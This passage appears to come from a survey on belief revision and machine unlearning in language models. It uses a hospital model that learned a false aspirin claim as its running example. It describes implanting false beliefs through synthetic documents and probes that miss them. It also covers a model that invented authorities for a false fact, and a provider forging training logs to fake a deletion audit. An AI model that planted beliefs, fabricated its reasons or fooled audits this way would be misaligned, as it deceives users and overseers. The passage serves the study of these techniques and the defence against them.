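Some researchers avoid the problem by working with a belief base, a list of the sentences someone holds independently of other beliefs, rather than everything those sentences imply. The pharmacist's base had only the sentence about the trial in children, so deleting it leaves nothing that could bring the belief back.

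Two bases can also imply the same things but respond differently to a withdrawal. Let $a$ be "aspirin is safe for all children" and $b$ be "aspirin suits this eight-year-old with flu". The bases $\{a, b\}$ and $\{a,\ a \rightarrow b\}$ have the same consequences, but deleting $a$ leaves $b$ in the first and only the conditional in the second. Both would have given identical answers before the deletion, so question-and-answer tests on the hospital's model before the withdrawal can't show, even in principle, which of its conclusions should survive.

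### Whether reasons are worth keeping

People often can't remember why they believe something. In *Change in View* (1986), the philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that people don't keep track of how their beliefs justify one another, so they can't tell when new evidence has undermined an old belief. He didn't regard this as a failing, because he thought a person can reasonably keep believing something until they have a special reason against it, and forgetting the original grounds is not such a reason.

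The argument draws on psychological experiments. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (1975), Ross, Lepper and Hubbard gave students false feedback on how well they had done in an unfamiliar task, then explained that the feedback had been decided in advance and at random. Students' impressions of their own ability could persist anyway. In *Perseverance of Social Theories* (1980), Anderson, Lepper and Ross used case studies suggesting that risk-takers make better, or worse, firefighters. Participants could keep believing this even after learning that the cases were fictitious.

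This is good evidence that people keep beliefs whose original basis has gone, but weaker evidence that they don't keep track of their reasons. Anderson and colleagues asked some participants to write down an explanation of the supposed relationship, and attributed the belief's persistence partly to such explanations. Someone who has worked out why bold people might fight fires well has an argument that doesn't rest on the case studies. A truth maintenance system that had recorded that argument would also have kept the belief.

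Gärdenfors (1990), in *The dynamics of belief systems*, also objected that justifications are seldom withdrawn, so the benefits of tracking them are "by far, outweighed by the costs". Gärdenfors hoped that an entrenchment ordering could serve the same purpose. If rain is the only reason Oscar wears a hat, the ordering can reflect this, so that giving up "it is raining" also means giving up "Oscar is wearing a hat".

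Doyle replied that a useful machine needn't reason the way people do, and that it can record reasons without consulting them at every change. A truth maintenance system can also follow Harman's principle by giving each belief a default reason that applies until somebody challenges it. An ordering that contained all the information in the reasons would have to change whenever they did, so it would be unlikely to take much less work to maintain. The best available method for recovering reasons from an ordering also fails when a belief has two independent reasons, as with the pharmacy's stock of aspirin.

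Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, argued that no theory of belief change can work without the arguments behind the beliefs. *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* (1994) proves that the two approaches are mathematically equivalent, but someone still has to provide either the reasons for the beliefs or an ordering that can replace them.

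Doyle's position seems stronger for machines, at least for claims that can hurt someone. Computational limits give little reason to prefer the other side, since *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) describes exact AGM revision as infeasible at large scale. Updating a truth maintenance system takes comparatively little computation if no reason depends on the absence of a belief. At worst, the time is proportional to the cube of the number of beliefs. A self-modifying system could in principle store the reasons for its beliefs alongside its weights. An ordinary language model has neither recorded reasons nor an explicit ordering of its beliefs, and the hospital's update log lists the pages used in training but not the conclusions the model drew from them.

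### Edited facts and their consequences

A language model might work out its conclusion about the eight-year-old each time from the claim that aspirin is safe for all children, in which case removing the claim changes the conclusion automatically. Or it might have stored the conclusion separately, perhaps because a later transcript contained it. The conclusion may then remain after the claim is removed, and it can be hard to trace to the claim. In the linear memory described earlier, for example, a value stored at one key has no record of any other value it came from.

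Researchers test this by editing a fact, with ROME or a similar method, and then asking the model about things that should change as a result. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier tests in which such edits generalised poorly. With real facts, nobody can say exactly how much the model's confidence in a given consequence should change, so Hase and colleagues built a small world in which they could calculate it.

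They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences, using names and relations from Wikidata, and trained a model with 83 million weights on them. Some properties in this world make others more likely. Where people studied, for example, affects their probable occupation. The researchers also fitted a Bayesian model, which stands in for an ideally rational reader and learns by counting. If $n_o$ sentences give the answer $o$ to a question, its probability is

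$$p(o) = \frac{1 + n_o}{\sum_{o'} (1 + n_{o'})}$$

To predict a person's occupation, the Bayesian model averages over the universities where the person may have studied. Suppose it assigns a 95% probability to one university, where 60% of former students become politicians, and 5% to another, where 10% do. The probability that this person is a politician is then $0.95 \times 0.6 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.575$.

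The researchers treated each edit as new evidence with a stated weight, for instance 1,000 extra sentences. They made each edit to the language model with a rank-one adapter and compared the model's answers with the Bayesian ones. The model always got the edited fact right. On related questions whose answers should have changed, its accuracy was 97% before the edit and 1% after it. In one example, the model learned that Grace Stone Coates had studied at the university of San Salvador, but it still gave her most likely occupation as Hollywood producer, when in this world it should have switched to politician. It also didn't accept the same sentence with "is true" added at the end.

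The one per cent figure comes from a tiny model that hadn't learned to use words like "not" and "or" properly even before the edit. Hase and colleagues say a larger model might do better. Still, the experiment shows that an edit can succeed completely on the fact itself and leave the claims that follow from it unchanged. If the hospital's engineers edited the aspirin claim away, they would have to check the fever plans separately.

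The same researchers list twelve problems with treating editing as belief revision, and several of them apply to the hospital:

- Denying a claim often leaves many possibilities open. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, it wouldn't be clear where the prime minister did live. Likewise, "aspirin is not safe for all children" doesn't settle which children may take it.
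- An edit usually consists of a bare sentence, with no source and no evidence. A person who heard that a trial had been retracted would want to know by whom and why.
- The rational response depends on what else the model believes, and editing tests had not checked this. Two models could properly draw different conclusions from the same retraction.
- A model may represent what various authors would say without holding one set of beliefs of its own, and then it is unclear whose belief the edit changes.
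- Training on fixed text never required the model to revise anything. It would be surprising if a few more steps of the same kind of training set off a process of rational revision.

The first of these is mostly a practical matter for aspirin, because doctors can say what follows from the correction. The last seems the most serious, since it suggests that better editing formulas alone won't fix the consequences. Nearly all the benchmarks also change true answers into false ones, whereas the hospital wants to change false answers into true ones. Earlier research found that implanting a falsehood is easier than correcting a mistaken belief.

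### Claims taught through documents

Besides editing a model, researchers can teach it one claim through synthetic document finetuning, which Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied in *Believe It or Not*. They start with several paragraphs describing a world in which some false claim is true, including its background and implications. A language model then writes 40,000 varied documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbook passages. They train an adapter on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages so that the model doesn't bring up the claim everywhere.

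They aim for what they call belief depth. A deep belief affects the model's work on related tasks, holds up when challenged, and has an internal representation similar to those of things the model learned in its original training. They used this standard to compare document training with persuasive prompts and AlphaEdit, implanting 24 false claims in a Llama 3.3 model with 70 billion weights.

One of the claims was that cakes bake at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. The tests included writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a bakery, and estimating a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. Models that had learned their claims from documents generally applied them in tasks like these. Prompted models did too, but they often gave the claim up when another model argued against it. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting only one aspect of a claim.

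The beliefs taught through documents mostly persisted when the researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles. In a separate test on a Qwen3 model, letting it reason longer made almost no difference.

Claims that contradict basic knowledge were the main exception. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified the error when asked to criticise a text stating it.

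The researchers also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal vectors. Probes trained on ordinary facts mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the correct ones as false. Stricter probes, trained to catch implanted falsehoods, caught most of them but missed the most plausible ones, including every claim about events after the model's original training data ended. Even when a probe catches a claim, the model may not disbelieve it, because the probe may be detecting the odd style of the synthetic documents.

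Document training is therefore much better than editing at carrying a claim through to its consequences, but it may also make those consequences harder to withdraw. The documents spell out many of the claim's implications, so the model can learn each one directly from the text instead of inferring it from the claim. Some effects went beyond what the documents spelled out (the false law of gravity changed estimates of how likely astronomers are to find exoplanets), so direct learning can't explain all of them. Slocum and colleagues implanted beliefs and did not remove them, so their results don't show how many of the implications would remain after the central claim was withdrawn.

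The hospital's model learned its claim from a few pages, not 40,000 documents, so the claim may be fairly shallow. But the variety of those documents was a key cause of depth, so a claim that appears in a dosing table, a forum thread and several months of transcripts could be deeper than the page count suggests.

Keeping the claim in the prompt would make withdrawal much easier, since someone could delete the line. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make a model believe a prompted claim as deeply as one learned from training documents. They trained a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights on documents about thousands of false facts, with a tag before each document stating its fact, and then put new facts in the tag. On simple questions, the model trained on ten thousand facts treated the new fact as its own knowledge 86% of the time,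 compared with 9% for the original model.

On some tests of a fact's consequences, the model did nearly as well as models that had learned one fact from 10,000 documents, but it abandoned the fact more easily when a user pushed back. The researchers also trained the model to answer normally when the tag was empty, so deleting the line should remove both the fact and any conclusions the model draws from it while answering.

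In some answers, the model invented authorities for the false fact and dismissed the true one as outdated. It had taken the false fact from a line in the prompt, and the reasons it gave had nothing to do with that line. Asking a model for its reasons can therefore be an unreliable way to reconstruct them.

### Evidence withdrawn during a conversation

In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (November 2026), Park, Lim and Choi tested something very close to the pharmacy example. They gave ten open-weight models some evidence and a question, then withdrew part of the evidence and asked again. In half the cases the remaining evidence still supported the original answer, and in the other half it supported a different one.

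Their simplest task was to choose the candidate with priority, or the highest scorer if nobody had priority. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority, so the answer is B. After the researchers withdraw B's priority, the answer is still B, but now because B has the highest score. If A had scored highest, the answer would change to A.

The other tasks involved keeping track of changing situations (bAbI) and logical inference (FOLIO and ProofWriter). These are the average percentages of correct answers when the models replied without writing out any reasoning:

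| Task | Before withdrawal | After, answer should stay | After, answer should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100.0 | 46.7 | 93.1 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 56.4 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 81.3 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 42.3 |

On the candidate task, models often abandoned a correct answer when only one of its two supports was withdrawn. A model that always abandons its first answer will do well whenever the answer should change, so the 93.1% is less impressive than it looks. One Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights was right in every case where the answer should change but in only 17.1% of those where it should stay. Models differed a lot, and a Llama 3.1 model was right in 91.1% of the cases where the answer should stay.

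Writing out brief reasoning raised the average for those cases from 46.7% to 74.5%. Telling models to review the remaining evidence added only about 3 percentage points across the four tasks, while fine-tuning on a task added 31.5 to 53.2 points, depending on the task. But models trained on the candidate task gained only 2 to 6 points on the others, so they may have learned that kind of puzzle rather than a general habit of checking what evidence is left.

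The experiment leaves the original evidence, the first answer and the withdrawal in the conversation, where the model can read them, so it can't show what happens to a stored conclusion when engineers remove its premise from the weights. It does suggest a problem with the obvious workaround of telling the hospital's model about the retraction and letting it work out the consequences. The tested models often failed at that even with all the evidence in their context, although the largest had only 32 billion weights and the strongest current models may do much better.

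### When retraining and reasoning disagree

Under retrain equivalence, an altered model should match the model that training without the withdrawn claim would have produced, whereas under rational belief revision it should believe what the remaining evidence supports. The two standards agree in the simplest case, a Bayesian reader who learns by counting. Suppose this reader has seen eight statements that aspirin is unsafe for some children and two that it is safe for all. The probability of "safe" is $(1+2)/(2+10) = 0.25$. Removing the two false statements lowers it to $(1+0)/(2+8) = 0.10$, the same probability that a reader who had never seen them would assign.

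The agreement depends on the withdrawal itself carrying no information, but real withdrawals usually carry some. If the two false statements came from one supplier, a sensible reader will also trust that supplier's other pages less. The retrained model never saw the false pages, so it gives the supplier's other pages as much weight as before. To match it, the hospital's model would have to leave out what the hospital has learned about the supplier.

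Later training material can also lead the two standards to different results. Suppose it includes a transcript in which a nurse approved the model's aspirin recommendation. A model retrained on the same material learns from that transcript. Someone revising beliefs rationally would ask whether the nurse knew something about aspirin or simply trusted the model, and would discount the transcript if the nurse had simply trusted the model.

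A model can also learn something correct only because it first learned a false claim. Suppose a doctor, alarmed by the model's answer based on a false claim about aspirin, typed in the correct paracetamol doses for children, and a later update taught them to the model. Without the false claim, that conversation would not have happened, and the model might not know the doses. But the doses are correct and backed by the doctor's knowledge, so there is no good reason to give them up.

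Retrained models also have faults. Before any edit, the small model Hase and colleagues built violated the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, with an average error of 0.22. Under retrain equivalence, an altered model is successful if it reproduces errors like that.

The right standard depends on why someone wants the claim removed. A patient who asks a company to erase personal data wants the data to have no further influence, and retrain equivalence captures that aim well. The hospital wants its model to give good advice about children with fevers, and would probably also like the model to retain the information that the claim was false, in case the supplier sends it again. Rational revision suits the hospital's aim better, but it is much harder to measure, because someone who knows medicine has to work out what the remaining evidence supports, one conclusion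 at a time.

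## Testing whether a claim is gone

Suppose the hospital's engineers have altered their model, and it now gives the answer they wanted, that children should not take aspirin. A model can stop giving an old answer without losing what it learned, because the network produces an answer in several steps, and further training can break one step while leaving the others intact.

In a simple model with two weights in sequence, the score for the aspirin claim is the product $ab$, where $a$ stores the claim and $b$ connects it to the output. After the false update, both weights are 1, so the score is 1. An unlearning method then sets $b$ to 0 and leaves $a$ unchanged, which lowers the score to 0. A model that never saw the false pages might have small random weights, such as $a = b = 0.1$, and a score of 0.01. The two scores are nearly the same, so comparing them would not reveal that the first model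 still stores the claim in $a$.

Now train both models for one step on the false claim, with half the squared distance from 1 as the loss and a step size of 0.5. Each weight moves in proportion to the other one:

$$\text{altered: } (1,\,0) \to (1,\,0.5), \text{ score } 0.50 \qquad \text{never taught: } (0.1,\,0.1) \to (0.15,\,0.15), \text{ score } 0.02$$

The weakest tests of whether a claim has been removed check only the model's answers. The strongest retrain a copy of the model, as in this example, where the altered model is halfway back to the claim after a single retraining step.

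### Questions and rewordings

If the model still says that aspirin is safe for all children, the removal has failed, unless the model would have reached the same answer from its other material. If it answers correctly, the engineers learn only that this wording of the question no longer prompts the model to repeat the claim. Yu and colleagues found that gradient ascent on one wording of an answer can leave another wording intact.

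The engineers should therefore ask in many wordings, and in every language that the hospital's patients use, since training against English pages may not change an answer in Portuguese. They should also set tasks that depend on the claim, such as writing a fever plan. One bad answer shows that the model can still use the claim. Several hundred good answers suggest that ordinary users are unlikely to encounter it, which matters a great deal for safety, but they are weak evidence that the claim is gone from the weights.

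### The probability of the old answer

A claim can disappear from a model's answers only because another answer has become more probable. Engineers can check for this by measuring the probability of the false statement. Among the facts that O'Neill and colleagues taught in sequence, those the model got wrong on every question typically kept more than half of the log-probability they gained in their original training.

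The measurement needs a baseline, because every model gives every sentence some probability. If the tested model gives the false statement a clearly higher probability than a model that was never taught it, a trace remains, though the tested model may be unable to use it. If the two probabilities match, the test has found no trace with this sentence.

Two models taught the same things won't match exactly. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) planned to treat two models as equivalent if a standard distance between their answer probabilities was at most 0.03. But models with the same training history and different random seeds were already about 0.040 apart, so the planned test would have failed models that differed only by chance. Anyone who sets a tolerance for retrain equivalence should first measure how far apart two retrained models are.

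### Planted strings

Auditors can check a removal procedure with canaries, which are distinctive strings they plant in the training data. They then know exactly what the model was taught, and the strings are unlikely to occur anywhere else. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, did this with 60 invented authors and a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each author had a short biography containing a distinctive phrase. After the model had memorised the biographies, the researchers applied Negative Preference Optimization to the final answers only.

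One study used two tests to check whether a model had unlearned a set of phrases. The first gave the model the first six words of a phrase, such as "The Crimson Tide of Calabar was", and checked whether its answer contained the whole phrase. The success rate fell from 100% before unlearning to 60% afterwards. The second fed the model the correct phrase one token at a time and checked at each point whether its top choice for the next token was right. It was right 90% to 96% of the time. The model seems to have forgotten many of the phrases by the first measure, but almost nothing by the second.

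Part of the disagreement comes from how the measures count mistakes. A model that stops too early fails the first test completely, but may get only one token wrong in the second, which supplies the correct token and continues. The researchers looked at 14 cases in which the written reasoning contained the phrase but the answer did not. In 12 of them, the answer stopped early, right after repeating the six words.

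The high token score doesn't prove that the model remembered the phrases either. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no baselines with shuffled openings or the wrong author, so nobody knows how many tokens the model could have predicted from the preceding words alone. For this reason, they call the score a sanity check and not evidence of retention.

In a second training run with a different random seed, the model reproduced 68% of the phrases when it wrote its own reasoning, and 98% to 100% when the researchers replaced that reasoning with a short stock sentence or with nothing. The weights were the same in these tests, so they must still have stored phrases that the model failed to reproduce when it wrote its own reasoning. In the first run, the same replacement lowered recall from 60% to 37% or less. An auditor who tested only one run, or only one way of prompting, could have concluded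 either that phrases had been lost or that they were still there.

The hospital could get a suitable baseline with little extra work by writing twice as many strings as it needs, planting a randomly chosen half in an update, and testing both halves after the removal. If the model still completes the planted strings more easily than the unplanted ones, the removal procedure leaves traces of them.

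### Information the model cannot use

Probes of a model's internal vectors can find information that doesn't appear in its answers. In *Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks*, Kim and Choi (2026) taught a Llama model with about 1 billion weights to recognise 40 relations, such as a person's city of death, in a sequence of eight tasks. Their method protects earlier tasks by limiting how far the weights can move in directions that those tasks used. When they disabled or scrambled this protection during the fifth task, the model's accuracy on the earlier tasks fell by 80 to 82 percentage points. Yet a new probe trained on the altered model's vectors separated the earlier relations nearly as well as a probe on the undamaged model.

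The probe from the undamaged model did not work on the altered one, so the information, though still there, had changed form, and the output layer could no longer use it. In a related run, the researchers protected every part of the network except the output layer. A rank-one correction to the internal vectors then closed 95% of the gap between the model's own answers and those of a new probe. A small change can therefore remove or restore a network's use of a great deal of knowledge.

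A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the training under investigation put it there. In Kim and Choi's comparison, a probe on a protected model reached 77.2% on the earlier tasks after all eight tasks. A probe on a model whose main network they had frozen after the first task reached 75.4%, although that network had never trained on most of the earlier tasks. Much of what the probe found was probably a general ability to tell such sentences apart. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is gone, because a different probe or another layer might have succeeded.

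Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, compare unlearned models with one that was never taught the claim. They ask about an invented author without giving the name, then translate vectors from the model's middle and later layers into words. They count the name as accessible if it is among the ten strongest candidates but missing from the answer. A score of 0 means the name is as accessible as in a model retrained without the author, and 1 means it is as accessible as before unlearning. Across 398 publicly released models, altered by eight methods, the median score was 0.69, and 85% of the models scored above 0.

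When the researchers trained the models further, those with higher scores tended to need fewer steps to recover forgotten answers, with a rank correlation of −0.70. But the score was almost useless for predicting which facts would come back. Given one fact that returned and one that didn't, it identified the one that returned 50% to 56% of the time, depending on the version, where guessing gives 50%. The hospital could use a test like this to detect that its removal procedure is shallow, but not to confirm that the aspirin claim in particular is gone.

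### How quickly the claim returns

In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured memory by how much faster a person relearned material they seemed to have forgotten. Engineers can test a network the same way. They copy the altered model, train the copy briefly on related material, and give identical training to a model that was never taught the claim. If the copy learns the claim sooner, traces of it were still in the altered model's weights.

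When relearning speed is used to test whether a claim is gone, the choice of comparison network matters a great deal. Xie (2026), in *SoftModel*, trained small networks on one kind of data, then on another, then on the first again. The networks recovered their old skill in 2 to 3 batches, while a fresh network needed 20 to 29. But a fresh network has learned nothing, so some of the difference may come from general skills rather than memory of the old material.

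Zhou's experiment isolates memory of a single fact. It uses invented facts, such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium", and three versions of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. The first version learned each fact. The second trained on the same names and answers, but its training data never connected them. The third learned a wrong answer to each question. All three then trained on the same stream of new facts until the first had forgotten much of what it had learned.

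The version that had learned the fact relearned it faster than the second version did. The version with the wrong answer had no such advantage, so practice at answering the question doesn't seem to explain the result. Teaching a new fact took about four training steps, and earlier learning saved about 0.7 of a step, or 18%. The first version started with a small lead because the forgetting was only partial, but its advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for that lead.

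This is good evidence that single facts leave traces, but the reduction in steps is an average over 192 facts. For a single claim about aspirin, a reduction of less than one step would be very hard to distinguish from chance.

The test can also expose a model that passes every comparison of outputs. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on both English and Korean text, until almost no difference remained. By the standard of retrain equivalence, this is close to perfect unlearning. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster. The same happened with multiplication and division.

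A third model, which started from random weights and learned to copy the same outputs, was about as slow to learn Korean as the English-only model. This suggests unlearning first and then training a fresh network to copy the result. A version that needs less computation only partly randomises the old weights before the copying. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as strongly as one retrained on filtered data, and took 60% to 80% as much computation to produce.

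### Does unlearning survive further training?

The hospital will keep updating its model, so whether a removed claim stays gone after further training matters in practice as well as for diagnosis. Removed knowledge often returns. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. Brief retraining raised their accuracy on that knowledge by 27 percentage points after the unlearning method RMU and by 30 points after a variant of it. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that training on a few forgotten or related examples fully restored such knowledge. Training on one of the two subjects also restored the other, but training on unrelated examples restored nothing.

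Training can bring back a forgotten claim even if the examples don't contain it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that models recovered forgotten material after training on separate, harmless text, and attributes this to similar sentence structure in the two. If that holds for the hospital's model, a later update with many sentences like "Paracetamol is safe for most children" might revive the aspirin claim without mentioning aspirin.

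Some removals hold up much better under retraining. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), a model unlearned with a version of Negative Preference Optimization that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole stayed close to the never-taught model throughout retraining on a tenth of the forgotten data. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) tested a model that answers questions about images. Retraining on 20% of the forgotten images raised its accuracy on them only from 29.3% to 30.6%.

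The name of the method is a poor guide to which removals will hold. Song and colleagues retrained unlearned models on questions about some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. They counted an answer as revived if it recovered at least half of its original overlap with the true answer. "Deep" and "shallow" refer to a separate test, which transplants internal vectors between models to see how much of the knowledge is left:

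| Model | Accessibility score before retraining | Answers revived |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, deep removal | 0.05 | 0.0% |
| GradDiff, deep removal | 0.09 | 2.5% |
| RMU, shallow removal | 0.59 | 69.5% |
| GradDiff, shallow removal | 0.62 | 80.0% |
| Trained without a penalty on the score | 0.67 | 28.3% |
| Trained with the strongest penalty on the score | 0.55 | 38.7% |

The same two methods removed claims almost completely with some settings and hardly at all with others. For the last two rows, the researchers trained models to lower the accessibility score itself. The score fell, but more answers came back. A hospital that uses a test to check its removals should therefore not also train the model to pass that test.

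Resistance to retraining can also be misleading. In the TRIAGE experiments, some models recovered little because unlearning had badly damaged their general abilities. In other cases, the retraining is too weak to reveal anything. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that no model recovered the forgotten text with plain gradient descent, while another training algorithm, Adafactor, damaged every model. Some models looked robust when retrained only on permitted material, but recovered most of the forgotten content once the retraining included some of that content. Failure to recover a claim is therefore weak evidence that it is gone, unless the same retraining revives the claim in a model known to have only suppressed it.

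### Proving what a model was trained on

A patient who has asked a company to delete their data may want proof, and the company could offer a comparison of the model before and after. Tiwary, Srivastava and A.P. (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, define such a measure. For a text with $n$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, it is the average drop in log-probability:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[\log p_{\text{before}}(y_t) - \log p_{\text{after}}(y_t)\big]$$

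Each probability depends on the question and the earlier tokens. If $G$ is large for the patient's data and close to zero for everyone else's, the company can show that it changed something specific. None of the eleven unlearning methods tested could provide this evidence, hide the deletion from outsiders, forget the requested data and keep the rest all at once.

Their remedy scores much better, but it also shows that such evidence proves little. Where $G$ is too small, they train the unlearned model to increase it. The deployed system then drafts its answers with the original model and rejects any draft for which $G$ is too large. This is suppression rather than removal by Bogen and colleagues' distinction, because the system still uses the original weights, with everything learned from the patient.

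Matching the outputs of a retrained model doesn't establish what a model was trained on. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the bilingual model had trained on a billion tokens of Korean, yet it gave nearly the same outputs as a model trained on none. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) adds that a provider could pass such a check without deleting anything if it isn't bound to its original training procedure and random choices.

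Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) explain in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that even identical weights would not show which examples a model was trained on. A training step usually averages the gradients of several examples, and different examples can have the same average. In the one-weight model of the aspirin claim, a batch with one false page that pulls the weight towards 1 and one sound page that pulls it towards 0 moves the weight towards 0.5. A batch of two vague pages that each pull the weight towards 0.5 produces exactly the same step, so nobody can tell from the resulting weight which batch the engineers used.

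Thudi and colleagues showed that such substitutions are possible, within a small error, for standard image datasets and networks. A dishonest provider could therefore keep its model unchanged, replace the withdrawn page in its training log with others that have nearly the same effect, and present the log as proof that it never used the page. An auditor who replayed the log would get almost the same weights. The researchers conclude that a provider can prove only that it carried out a particular unlearning procedure, and only with outside scrutiny.

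An auditor therefore needs a training record that the provider could not have rewritten afterwards. Fixing a hash of each batch before training makes it much harder to substitute different data later. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, also describes running the training inside a protected area of an Intel processor, which tracks the data and certifies the result. In *zkUnlearner* (2025), the provider uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that a fixed model came from correct training on a fixed dataset, without revealing the model or the data. After a deletion request, the provider retrains without the withdrawn data and issues a new proof.

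Such a proof covers only the withdrawn pages, so someone at the hospital would still have to test the final weights for the claim itself.

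## Designs that keep learned claims separable

The methods described so far for removing the aspirin claim all start from weights in which it is already mixed with everything else the hospital's model learned. Engineers can avoid some of this mixing by deciding before training which parts of a system each piece of material may change. A deletion is exact if it gives the same result as never having trained on the material. The designs below differ in how close they come to exact deletion and in how much learning they give up for it.

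### Separate models for separate data

SISA stands for Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated training. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, designed it for deletion requests under privacy law. It works in four steps:

1. Divide the training data into shards, with each page in only one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, and share nothing between the models.
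3. Within a shard, add the data one slice at a time, each time training on all the slices so far, and save the weights before adding the next.
4. Answer questions by a majority vote of the models.

To delete a page, engineers restore the weights saved before the model trained on the page's slice, then retrain that model without the page. The deletion is exact because the other models never trained on the page. With $S$ shards and $R$ slices in each, deleting one page is up to $S(R+1)/2$ times as fast as retraining everything.

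That best case requires the page to be in the last slice. If the hospital's ten updates were the slices, the aspirin page would be in slice three. Step $i$ trains on $i$ slices, so repeating steps three to ten takes 52/55 of the work of all ten. Slicing would therefore save only about 5%, and nearly all the saving would come from the shards.

Deleting several pages also reduces the saving, because eight pages placed at random in 20 shards fall in about 6.7 of them on average. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues measured a speed-up of 4.63 times for eight deletions on a simple task, but only 1.36 times for 39 deletions on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Grouping pages that may need deleting into the same shard helps, so the hospital might give each supplier its own shard.

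Accuracy falls because each model is trained on only a small part of the data. The drop was less than 2 percentage points on simple tasks but 19.45 on ImageNet. Starting each model from an already trained network reduced the drop to about 2 points, but the guarantee then doesn't cover the data used to train that network.

Another drawback of voting is that it can suppress true claims that appear in only one shard. If only one shard contains the false aspirin page, the other 19 models will probably outvote the model trained on it. They would also outvote that model on a genuine drug recall that appeared only in its shard.

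### Separate parts of one network

PALL, the method in *Privacy-Aware Lifelong Learning* (Özdenizci, Rueckert and Legenstein, 2025), keeps tasks apart inside a single network. For each new task, it selects a small share of the weights, between 5% and 20% in the main experiments. The selection can include weights trained for earlier tasks, but PALL adjusts only those that no other task uses. It then saves a list of the selected weights and a few example images with the network's outputs for them, and resets all unused weights to random values.

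To delete a task, engineers reset the weights that were trained on it. Some later tasks may rely on those weights, so the engineers briefly retrain the affected ones on the saved examples from the later tasks.

In a sequence of ten image-classification tasks with three deletions, PALL's average accuracy on the remaining tasks was 72.4%, compared with 73.2% for a separate full-size network per task. With 20 tasks from another dataset, PALL averaged 62.1% and the separate networks 61.7%. PALL needed at most 34 megabytes for those 20 tasks, while the separate networks could need 413.

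Özdenizci and colleagues call the deletion exact. That seems too strong when tasks share weights, as the two-weight memory from earlier shows. Suppose claim 1 sets the first weight to 1 and freezes it. Claim 2 has to return 0 for the key $(0.6, 0.8)$ and can adjust only the second weight, which therefore becomes $-0.75$. Now engineers delete claim 1 by resetting the first weight to 0. Claim 2's key returns $-0.6$, so they retrain the first weight on claim 2's saved example:

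$$0.6\,w_1 + 0.8 \times (-0.75) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w_1 = 1$$

Retraining restored the deleted claim exactly because claim 2's own weight still depended on it. A real network has many more shared weights, and retraining can fit the later tasks without returning those weights to their old values. Özdenizci and colleagues found that the retrained weights differed from the originals. But the later tasks' own weights, and the saved outputs used as retraining targets, still come from a network that had learned the deleted task.

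PALL also has to be told which task each question belongs to, and it deletes only whole tasks. The experiments all used images.

### Removable adapters

The hospital could keep its main network fixed and train one adapter for each monthly update. It could then delete an update by no longer loading its adapter.

Deleting adapter three is exact if the engineers trained every adapter on the bare network. In that case, they could also remove just the aspirin page by retraining adapter three without that page, which repeats one month of training instead of eight. If they trained adapter four with adapter three in place, adapter four may compensate for adapter three, and that compensation remains after adapter three is gone.

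But adapters trained separately may not work together. In the two-weight memory, claim 2's key should return 0 and already does with the starting weights $(0, 0)$, so its adapter would be empty. Claim 1's adapter adds $(1, 0)$. With both loaded, claim 2's key returns 0.6 instead of 0, although each adapter was correct by itself. Loading one adapter at a time avoids the conflict, but then the system needs a way to choose the right one, and the model can't combine what it learned in March with what it learned in June.

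A small adapter may also fail to learn much. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights. One of them, Cartridges, trains a small separate component for each stage and leaves the main network fixed. After training on Wikipedia articles whose facts had changed, the model scored an average of 0.8 points lower on the changed facts than before training. Cartridges is a method of compressing long texts, so this is weak evidence about adapters in general.

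### A few memory slots per fact

*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) stores facts in much smaller units. It replaces one MLP in a 1.3-billion-weight model with a memory layer, a table of a million slots. Each slot has a key and a value made of 1,024 numbers. For every token, the layer runs four lookups, each of which finds the 32 best-matching keys and combines their values.

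Training on a new fact changes the values in just 500 slots and freezes everything else. To choose slots that are specific to the fact, the software gives slot $i$ the score

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log \frac{|B| + 1}{b(i) + 1}$$

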